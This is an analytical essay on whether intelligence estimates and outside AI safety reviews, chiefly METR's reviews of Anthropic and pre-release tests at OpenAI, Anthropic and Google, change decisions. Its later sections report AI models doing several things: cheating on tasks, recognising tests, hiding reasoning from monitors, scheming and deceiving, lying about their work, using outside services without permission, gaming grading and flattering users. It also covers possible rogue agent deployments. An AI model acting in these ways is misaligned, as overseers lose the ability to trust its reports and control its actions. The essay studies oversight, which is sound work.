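The National Intelligence Estimate, the longest of the standard formats, is a written judgement on a major question, made on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies. In the early 1950s one office drafted each estimate from the agencies' contributions, about twenty specialists argued over it, and the heads of the agencies approved the final text. This process draws on a lot of expertise, but it also encourages wording that everybody can accept. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, estimates don't usually take account of the details of planned American actions, which is close to Kendall's complaint.

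The President's Daily Brief is a much shorter, classified summary for the president and a few senior officials. A briefer often presents it in person, answers questions and takes any they can't answer back to the analysts. Analysts learn from these questions what worries the president, which is the guidance Kent thought they needed. In *Intelligence Needs to Be in the Room*, Ellen McCarthy, a former head of intelligence at the State Department, argues that an intelligence officer should also be present while officials develop a policy, and should be trained to recognise when somebody is reshaping the intelligence to support it.

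Daily work can crowd out long-term analysis. *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, another article on the CIA's website, quotes an analyst whose time for long-term projects had fallen from 60% of the working day to 20–25%. Demand partly explains the shift. Busy policymakers often treat long-term analysis as a luxury, according to *Policymakers and intel analysts* (2012), a conference report in Small Wars Journal. An agency that measures success by how often policymakers use its work will tend to focus on current events.

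In a third format, rival teams work on the same question. In 1976 the CIA, under George H. W. Bush, gave a panel of outside experts access to its secret material on the Soviet Union. Most members of the panel, known as Team B, already thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet threat, and the panel concluded that it was. A reviewer for E-International Relations considers Team B arguably as wrong as the analysts who later assessed Iraq's weapons.

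A rival team's disagreement is weak evidence if the team would probably have disagreed anyway. Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real. A panel of hawks would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, so their warning raises the probability only to 53%. A more neutral panel might also warn 90% of the time if the threat were real, but only 20% of the time if it weren't. Its warning would raise the probability to 82%. A sponsor who chooses members for their opinions therefore loses most of the information the exercise could have provided.

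### What does "serious possibility" mean?

Even attentive readers can misunderstand an estimate. In March 1951 American analysts judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the State Department's head of policy planning asked Kent, by then a senior official in the office that wrote the estimates, what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

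Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. They had spent days agreeing on the phrase but understood it differently. *NIE-29/1*, the May 1951 update to the estimate, repeated the phrase unchanged.

The difference could easily have changed a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the attack came. It is worth buying if the probability of attack is above 40%. Two readers who both accept the estimate should then make opposite decisions if one takes "serious possibility" to mean 20% and the other takes it to mean 80%.

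Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for events to which analysts couldn't assign odds, and banned modifiers in front of it. Kent also warned against combining hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, then "we believe it likely" would mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%, which is rarely what the writer intends.

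Some colleagues laughed at the table, and others objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent called these opponents the "poets" and admitted that they had a point, since a careful writer can't force a careless reader to notice the difference between "probable" and "almost certain". He also saw that calling a 30% risk of something terrible "improbable" would wrongly reassure readers. He gave up trying to print the table in every estimate.

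Anyone who reports a risk in writing can avoid the worst misunderstandings by giving a number or a range beside the words and stating the event and period it covers. If several people sign the finding, they can each write down a number privately first, which would have exposed the disagreement over Yugoslavia in a few minutes. But numbers won't make people use the finding. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovation in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about why American agencies hadn't systematically adopted prediction markets and polls, which often forecast better than traditional analysis. One of the three main barriers was that decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities.

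### The estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They judged that Iraq was making chemical weapons, had biological weapons and was still trying to get a nuclear bomb. Much of this was wrong. According to Rovner, the agencies put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, although no earlier estimate had gone above 100. They had no new information to justify the higher figure, which they based on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War.

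Pillar denies that the estimate caused the war, although it can look like a disastrous example of analysis moving policy. In an article quoted at length in Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006), he recalled that Congress, not the administration, had requested the estimate, and that no administration policymaker asked him for any assessment on Iraq until a year into the war. The estimate also contained arguments against invading. Analysts thought Iraq was probably several years from a nuclear weapon, and that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to use unconventional weapons against the United States unless his regime was in mortal danger. According to Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), Pillar later argued that President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, hadn't read the whole estimate and that the public case for war was already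 under way.

Pillar had an obvious interest in clearing the analysts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence* (2006) objected that he offered little evidence about why the administration chose war, and FPRI's *Paul Pillar on Iraq* (2006) insisted that the estimate was "dead wrong" and that Secretary of State Colin Powell had relied on it. Both sides may be partly right, because an estimate can help a president persuade others without influencing the president's own choice. Powell presented the weapons intelligence to the United Nations with the director of the CIA sitting behind him, and members of Congress cited the estimate to explain their votes for war. This symbolic use of the estimate probably had large consequences.

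How far policymakers influenced the estimate is a separate dispute. Rovner believes that pressure from the summer of 2002 onwards, mostly repeated questions, made the conclusions more ominous and removed signs of doubt. Pillar thinks the main judgements about weapons would have been much the same without pressure, because nearly everybody shared them, but that analysts would have chosen different caveats and emphasis. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure, accused the CIA only of "politicization late in the day". A reply in *The New York Review of Books* objected that late in the day was when it mattered. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said the sudden change in the assessments suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

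The evidence that the pressure affected how certain the analysts sounded is stronger than the evidence that it created their mistaken beliefs. Analysts had suspected for years that Iraq kept some weapons, but until mid-2002 they had been open about how little they knew. Three days after completing the estimate, the CIA published a public version that left out phrases such as "we judge" and played down the disagreements between agencies. This made the suspicion look like a fact to readers who might otherwise have opposed a war.

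Publication also made the mistake harder to correct. When inspectors returned to Iraq and reported no sign of a revived weapons programme, neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered. Rovner argues this was partly because they would have had to admit publicly that they had been wrong.

American agencies produced two other joint assessments before the invasion, about what would happen in Iraq and the region after Saddam fell. The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right* describes the agencies' work on post-Saddam Iraq as "dead-on". Pillar recalled that almost none of what they knew about the aftermath was secret, since it came from experts on Iraqi history and culture. The accurate assessments attracted little notice, unlike the inaccurate one, which became famous because it supported something the administration wanted to do.

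### Why analysis rarely settles a decision

Strategic analysis would often have little effect even if nobody tried to distort it, because it duplicates work that decision-makers do for themselves. A president or secretary of state forms a view of a foreign crisis from advisers, diplomats, newspapers and conversations with other leaders. Analysts add little if they agree with that view, and if they disagree, the decision-maker usually prefers the view he or she helped to form.

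That preference can be reasonable. Pillar accepts that policymakers are entitled, even obliged, to do their own analysis, and that they are sometimes right. According to an article in War on the Rocks, analysts are often junior, anonymous and not responsible for the outcome, while the person they advise may have known the foreign leader in question for years.

Jervis adds that leaders need confidence, which analysts tend to undermine. *The Limits of Intelligence*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his argument, explains that presidents have to sell a policy to the public and live with having chosen it. Even good news can be unwelcome. When the CIA told President Johnson that other countries wouldn't fall to communism if South Vietnam did, it weakened one of the main reasons for fighting there.

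If duplication is the main obstacle, analysts should have the most influence where leaders can't easily form their own view. In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Weeks earlier, analysts had judged that the Soviets probably wouldn't put missiles there, and Kennedy had played down the danger in public. The photographs convinced him even though they contradicted the analysts' judgment and went against his political interest. But they showed a physical fact, and most strategic questions can't be settled by direct evidence like this.

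Analysts can also change how leaders understand a problem long before they have to make a decision about it. Kendall thought analysts' most important work was to influence how elected leaders pictured the world. Late in life, Kent warned that analysts who strive for influence come to seem like one more lobby. He thought influence might follow if they concentrated instead on being right and being believed.

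Such influence is hard to verify, because even an analyst whose work nobody reads can claim it. The claim is more credible when a government commits money and people in response to a new understanding of a problem. Pillar argues that American agencies had understood the threat from al-Qaeda for years before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, although the timing and method surprised them. That understanding led the Clinton administration to make extensive diplomatic, military and intelligence efforts against the group. It did not lead Clinton or Bush to invade Afghanistan or pay for sweeping security measures at home, which the United States did only after the attacks.

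## Do outside reviews and briefings change what AI developers do?

METR is a separate organisation that works closely with the people it advises, which is roughly the position Sherman Kent wanted for intelligence analysts. It takes no payment for evaluating models or reviewing companies' risk assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In most of them METR explains what it saw, what it objected to and what Anthropic rewrote, so they are probably the best public record of outside advice to an AI developer.

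### A question that exposed a mistake

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a trial run covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic had already released. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of either model sabotaging something important on its own initiative, for instance by tampering with safety research or poisoning later models' training data.

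METR received the full draft in August 2025, along with the planned redactions, an internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and samples of test data. It could question staff in a shared chat channel and in calls, and Anthropic let it talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. METR wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

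METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Anthropic was too sure of some of its reasons. Anthropic relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that if training had made it a habit, a model might conceal a bad motive, or notice that it was being tested, without writing out any reasoning.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a factual mistake. Many safety checks depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised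 parts of its report.

METR reported this change to the text. Anthropic checked METR's account before publication and didn't alter it, which makes the account more believable but doesn't quite confirm it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's report team said it largely agreed with the reviews and saw many ways to improve both the report and its safeguards.

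METR had also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought in future. It welcomed the steps Anthropic had suggested for later models, and Anthropic later explained publicly how it dealt with the problem in three models. This is as close as any of the four reviews came to affecting a decision about training. But METR doesn't claim that its advice was the reason, so the only evidence of an effect on training is the order of events.

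### What Anthropic rewrote and what it left

Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw another internal critique and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low.

METR's first main criticism was of the tests for hidden goals. Anthropic had put the model in artificial situations to see whether it would misbehave, and METR expected that models could recognise these as tests. The tests had also missed bad behaviour that METR knew about. For example, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks.

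The second criticism was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could be made into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. These five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and according to the report, none of the 16 believed it could be done.

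Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR published a separate review of each version. METR (2026) advises readers to use the review of the first version. A reader who saw only the second review would underestimate how much was wrong with the original report.

METR calls an objection "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim and "minor" if it is very unlikely to affect the conclusion. METR published its own totals for the pilot. The other figures come from counting the objections listed in its reviews. The figures for the May 2026 review of automated research assume revisions that METR expected but hadn't yet seen.

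| Review | Significant objections before and after revision | Minor objections before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| Automated research, May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

Some of the pilot's 12 remaining objections were new, so Anthropic resolved more of the original 23 than the totals suggest.

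The objections that disappeared were mostly ones that Anthropic could answer by rewriting. In the Opus 4.6 report, for instance, Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals. METR pointed out that other stages of training might produce them too, and dropped the point after the revision. Objections remained about how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test and how well it could evade monitoring without writing down its reasoning, because answering them required new experiments.

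METR also made recommendations that would have taken effort or money to carry out. One was that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of about 10%. METR's list of changes between the two versions contains only changes to the report. Similarly, the American cities reworded existing letters but rarely adopted new ones.

Anthropic could also have vetoed any of these reviews. It didn't, and METR reworded only one minor objection to the Opus 4.6 report to protect confidential information. A veto could still bias the public record. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would notice if it never appeared.

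### How METR could reject the evidence and accept the conclusion

In May 2026 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, the argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR saw an internal review, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress, the staff survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. The survey of 16 employees was again the main evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several reasons why it couldn't support the conclusion.

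- The lowest risk an employee could choose was "<50% chance". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at zero.
- The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. One table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which may have put pressure on them to change their minds.
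- The survey asked about replacing a researcher entirely. AI could speed up progress dramatically by doing all the experiments and programming while people still chose the direction.

The original version of the review, summarised by METR (2026), also found that Anthropic had counted one employee as saying that the model fell short of the threshold, though the employee had never directly said so. This employee was one of the five who first gave a worrying answer.

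METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original report to rely on.

Both verdicts can hold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 10% chance that the model can automate research. A survey with these faults might give a reassuring result 95% of the time if the model can't automate research and 60% of the time if it can, so a reassuring result lowers the reviewer's estimate only to about 7%. Months of public use without a worrying report might be 95% likely if the model can't automate research, but only 5% likely if it can. Together, the survey and the public use lower the estimate to about 0.4%, mostly because of the public use.

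But Anthropic had to decide whether to release Opus 4.6 before the public had used it, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that the company had enough evidence at the time. The agreement also gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw the model. In the updated review, METR expected only two corrections, one to acknowledge the missing answer and one to add the word "modest" to a description of the technical improvements the survey had asked about.

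METR's point about partial automation may have had a larger effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous risk report. The change may have come before METR's criticism or for other reasons, so the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism caused it.

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In March, METR had questioned the evidence for the "very low" rating, but nothing public shows that this prompted the change.

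METR's fourth review, in October 2026, covered that section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and weren't sure its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had kept out of the public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

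Anthropic again had a veto and again made no redactions. The report had been public for two months by then, and no revision or other decision is known to have followed from the review.

### Having to show the evidence

Anthropic has said that its contact with METR led to one change other than edits to a report, and that change didn't come from any of METR's recommendations. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents.

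In August, Anthropic staff preparing transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

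This reported change is fairly believable because Anthropic had to admit that its first search was incomplete. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap before METR had found anything, because they had to hand over evidence. They had discovered the mistake about training pressure in a similar way, when METR asked for details. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that outside reviewers may achieve more by asking for the underlying records than by criticising a finished argument.

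### Four companies and a silent exit

In early 2026 METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, to find out whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anybody's knowledge or permission. METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought. The companies also shared confidential information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast their models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided what confidential information of theirs METR could disclose.

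METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve this public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

But any company could leave without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its confidential information. A company with embarrassing results would have had the strongest reason to leave. Even if none left, METR knew it could lose a participant while it was writing the private reports and negotiating what to publish.

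METR says its need for good working relationships affected the project. That need led it to offer the silent exit and made it slower to challenge redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions and says it had more access and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. It accepts that the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies robustly to account, and it wants clearer rules on what they must disclose.

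This defence is reasonable for the published conclusions, since a cautious report written with good access may well be more accurate than a blunt one written without it. But the omissions probably reduced the report's influence, because an executive may find a general warning easier to ignore than the news that a rival monitors its agents better. Paul Pillar's point about intelligence analysts also applies here, in that advisers who know what would spoil the relationship can hold back without anyone threatening them.

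METR depends on AI developers mostly for access. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single company could easily sway it with money. But METR can't study Anthropic's internal models unless Anthropic gives it access, and Anthropic can use other evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and mentions early discussions with several more organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

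### Did METR make Anthropic admit that it had reached a threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the development of better AI. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and on 10 November Anthropic said it had reached the threshold. An outsider could easily conclude from the timing that METR had forced the admission.

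*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on METR's assessment, studying internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team's estimate applied to well-defined tasks, and the same day AP (2026) reported it as a doubling of the speed at which Anthropic develops AI. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

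The figure of 2 was uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3.

METR also directly disputed Anthropic's earlier position that it hadn't reached its early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the estimate, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. That would have made Anthropic's position harder to maintain.

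There is good reason to doubt that METR's estimate made the difference, however, because Anthropic had nearly reached the same conclusion in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the confidential version of the August report put the speed-up just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the company had already exceeded that. METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. A company that thinks it is that close to a threshold in August could cross it after a few more months of progress, without any outside help.

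The five-day gap is weak evidence about whether METR's review influenced Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so it must have seen the text before 5 November. It may have known METR's view for weeks, or made its own decision while METR was still working. Both examined much of the same internal data and could have reached the same conclusion independently.

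In an amended filing for a planned share sale, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, since the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. METR had also measured the rate of progress, so Anthropic's explanation is compatible with METR having influenced it. But Anthropic didn't credit METR, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

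The evidence therefore shows only that the announcement came after METR's estimate. A dated internal memo showing that Anthropic had planned to deny reaching the threshold but changed its mind after seeing METR's results would be much stronger evidence of influence. The estimate may have sped up the announcement or made it harder to avoid without being the main reason for it.

Outsiders are unlikely to settle this from the assessment itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check how well the redacted evidence supported either company's view of the threshold.

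### Public ratings and private briefings

Organisations with no access to a company can still grade what it publishes. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, gives developers letter grades in its AI Safety Index, and in July 2025 the best grade was a C+, for Anthropic. These grades encourage people to compare companies, which METR avoided, and a company can't stop the grading by withdrawing.

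There is no well-documented case of a developer changing a training or release decision because of a grade from an outside rater. The easiest way to improve a grade based on published policies is to publish a better policy. Suppose a developer adds conditions for halting development after a rater complains that it has none. The rater may have prompted the addition, but the timing alone wouldn't establish that without an explanation from the company. Even then, only the company's behaviour when a model meets those conditions would show whether its decisions had changed.

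Almost nothing is public about private briefings at AI developers. METR's four confidential reports to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went to companies that could act on them, but outsiders can't tell who read them or whether they changed anything. METR's reviews of Anthropic partly describe the conversations behind them, and the clearest effects they record are on METR. In the Opus 4.6 review, for instance, METR had objected that Anthropic hadn't explained why the model was refusing fewer safety research tasks. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the explanation isn't public.

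This lack of evidence prevents a fair comparison between METR's reports and its briefings. The briefings may still lead to changes, since a company may fix a problem without announcing it.

Companies could reveal more without publishing the details of a weakness. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and OpenAI's follow-up. If developers regularly published similar summaries for private advice too, including the recommendations they rejected, outsiders could at least count how often developers acted on the advice.

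## When have test results delayed, restricted or stopped a release?

METR reviewed most of Anthropic's risk reports after the models were on sale. A test before release can have a more direct effect, because the developer can still postpone the release. Since May 2025, developers have restricted, delayed or cancelled at least five releases for safety reasons.

| Model | What the developer changed | Visible cost | Grade |
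|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Added stricter safeguards against weapons misuse | Extra computing power, some legitimate requests blocked | Reported change |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Gave access only to selected organisations | About two months before a comparable model went on general release | Reported change |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Delayed the release and limited help with hacking | Several weeks, plus constant monitoring | Reported change |
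| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled the planned launch | Two to seven weeks without a new top model | Reported change |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Withheld the model from the public | Unclear | Reported change at most |

None of these cases gets the top grade, because the findings that mattered seem to have come from the developers' own staff. Lost sales would be a better measure of cost, but outsiders can see little more than the dates.

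### Claude Opus 4 and the two warnings

A warning about biological weapons led to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. News reports often mentioned it alongside a warning about deception, which did not lead to those safeguards.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, found that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at tasks involved in acquiring a virus and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it. Different versions did well on different tests, so the team's report included the scores of every version it had tried during training. A second internal team wrote a critique of the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive read both before deciding. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), they hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for weapons but couldn't rule it out, so they released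 it under ASL-3, a standard Anthropic had never applied to a model before.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran the biology questions from one of its tests. The company also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Its measures included a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, which would make such a large file slow to steal.

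The final tests may have mattered less than this account suggests. When Anthropic released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that later models might need these protections, and it decided to use them for Opus 4 "proactively". By then it had presumably done much of the work, so reassuring final results might not have changed the plan. But earlier tests had already shown that Sonnet 3.7 gave people some help with weapons-related tasks, which was a reason to start preparing. The whole series of tests therefore seems to have influenced the decision more than the final results did.

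Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates when deception helped it reach a goal, although Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe that way. Anthropic said it had largely seen the same behaviour. It blamed most of it on the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever set the model up, which Anthropic reduced before release. Anthropic didn't have Apollo test the final version.

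Anthropic never released the version Apollo had tested, so in that narrow sense it followed Apollo's advice. But developers make many intermediate versions of a model and release few of them, and Anthropic says it already knew about the fault. Neither company has said that the advice changed the release, so the evidence shows only that the advice came before the release. Anthropic did publish the advice, which it could easily have left out.

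### Limiting help with hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in its ability to find them. This supports Anthropic's finding but doesn't show that the finding led Anthropic to limit the release. Anthropic could also have done so to save scarce computing power or to make the product sound impressive. Still, it gave up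 two months of general sales, which is a lot of revenue to lose for publicity.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are better documented. Under the company's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't know about, in many well-protected systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

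Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws in its attacks. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened web browser, and it built an attack that could take control of the computer when someone opened a web page file. OpenAI concluded from these results that the model was Critical.

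OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all uses in which the model had access to tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

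Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, Astra would review code for security problems and patch them but wouldn't write a demonstration attack. A small group of testers had broader access. OpenAI expected its monitors to occasionally interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

The Hugging Face incident accounts for part of the delay, including a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI kept some larger training runs on hold for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the incident and how much from the test results. The limits on hacking help are easier to attribute to the tests, because they match what the tests found. These limits also cost OpenAI fairly little revenue, because most customers never ask for a working attack on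 a browser and OpenAI could still sell the rest of Astra.

### Two models held back in one week

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, after its own researchers raised concerns during testing. Gangwar (2026), citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model didn't follow instructions closely enough and was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It also used outside services without asking permission, in ways that went beyond its task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

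Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay, while Gangwar called it a cancellation. The next Astra that OpenAI released was a different version, GPT-6.2, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. OpenAI had reportedly planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so the decision left it without a new top model for 17 to 47 days. It could also no longer show the model at its annual developers' conference, which began the day after the announcement.

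This is the clearest public case of test results ending a planned launch. OpenAI named specific faults, which were embarrassing for a company that sells agents to act on people's behalf. But OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be cautious at the time. Beaumont reports that it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due at the White House the next day. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. The same findings might not have stopped a launch that the company needed more.

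Two days later Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, reported that the model hadn't sabotaged safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. These mostly reassuring results don't by themselves explain why Google withheld the model.

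### When testers had only a feeling

OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well on its standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, so it had to weigh the good results against a vague complaint, and it released the update. Just before OpenAI withdrew it, an employee had boasted that the company had never shipped an update to this line of models so quickly.

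The user trial probably made OpenAI's decision worse. People tend to like flattery, at least at first, so a test of what users prefer would favour the fault that the experts had noticed. More trials of that kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, build tests for flattery, and let some users try new models and comment on them before launch. A public failure prompted these reported changes more than the testers did. OpenAI acted as it had promised when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later, but the researchers who objected to that model could describe specific acts of deception, which are harder to dismiss than a feeling.

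### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a four-step method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use.

1. Take recent conversations between users and an older model, and remove anything that identifies the users.
2. Delete the older model's last answer from each conversation.
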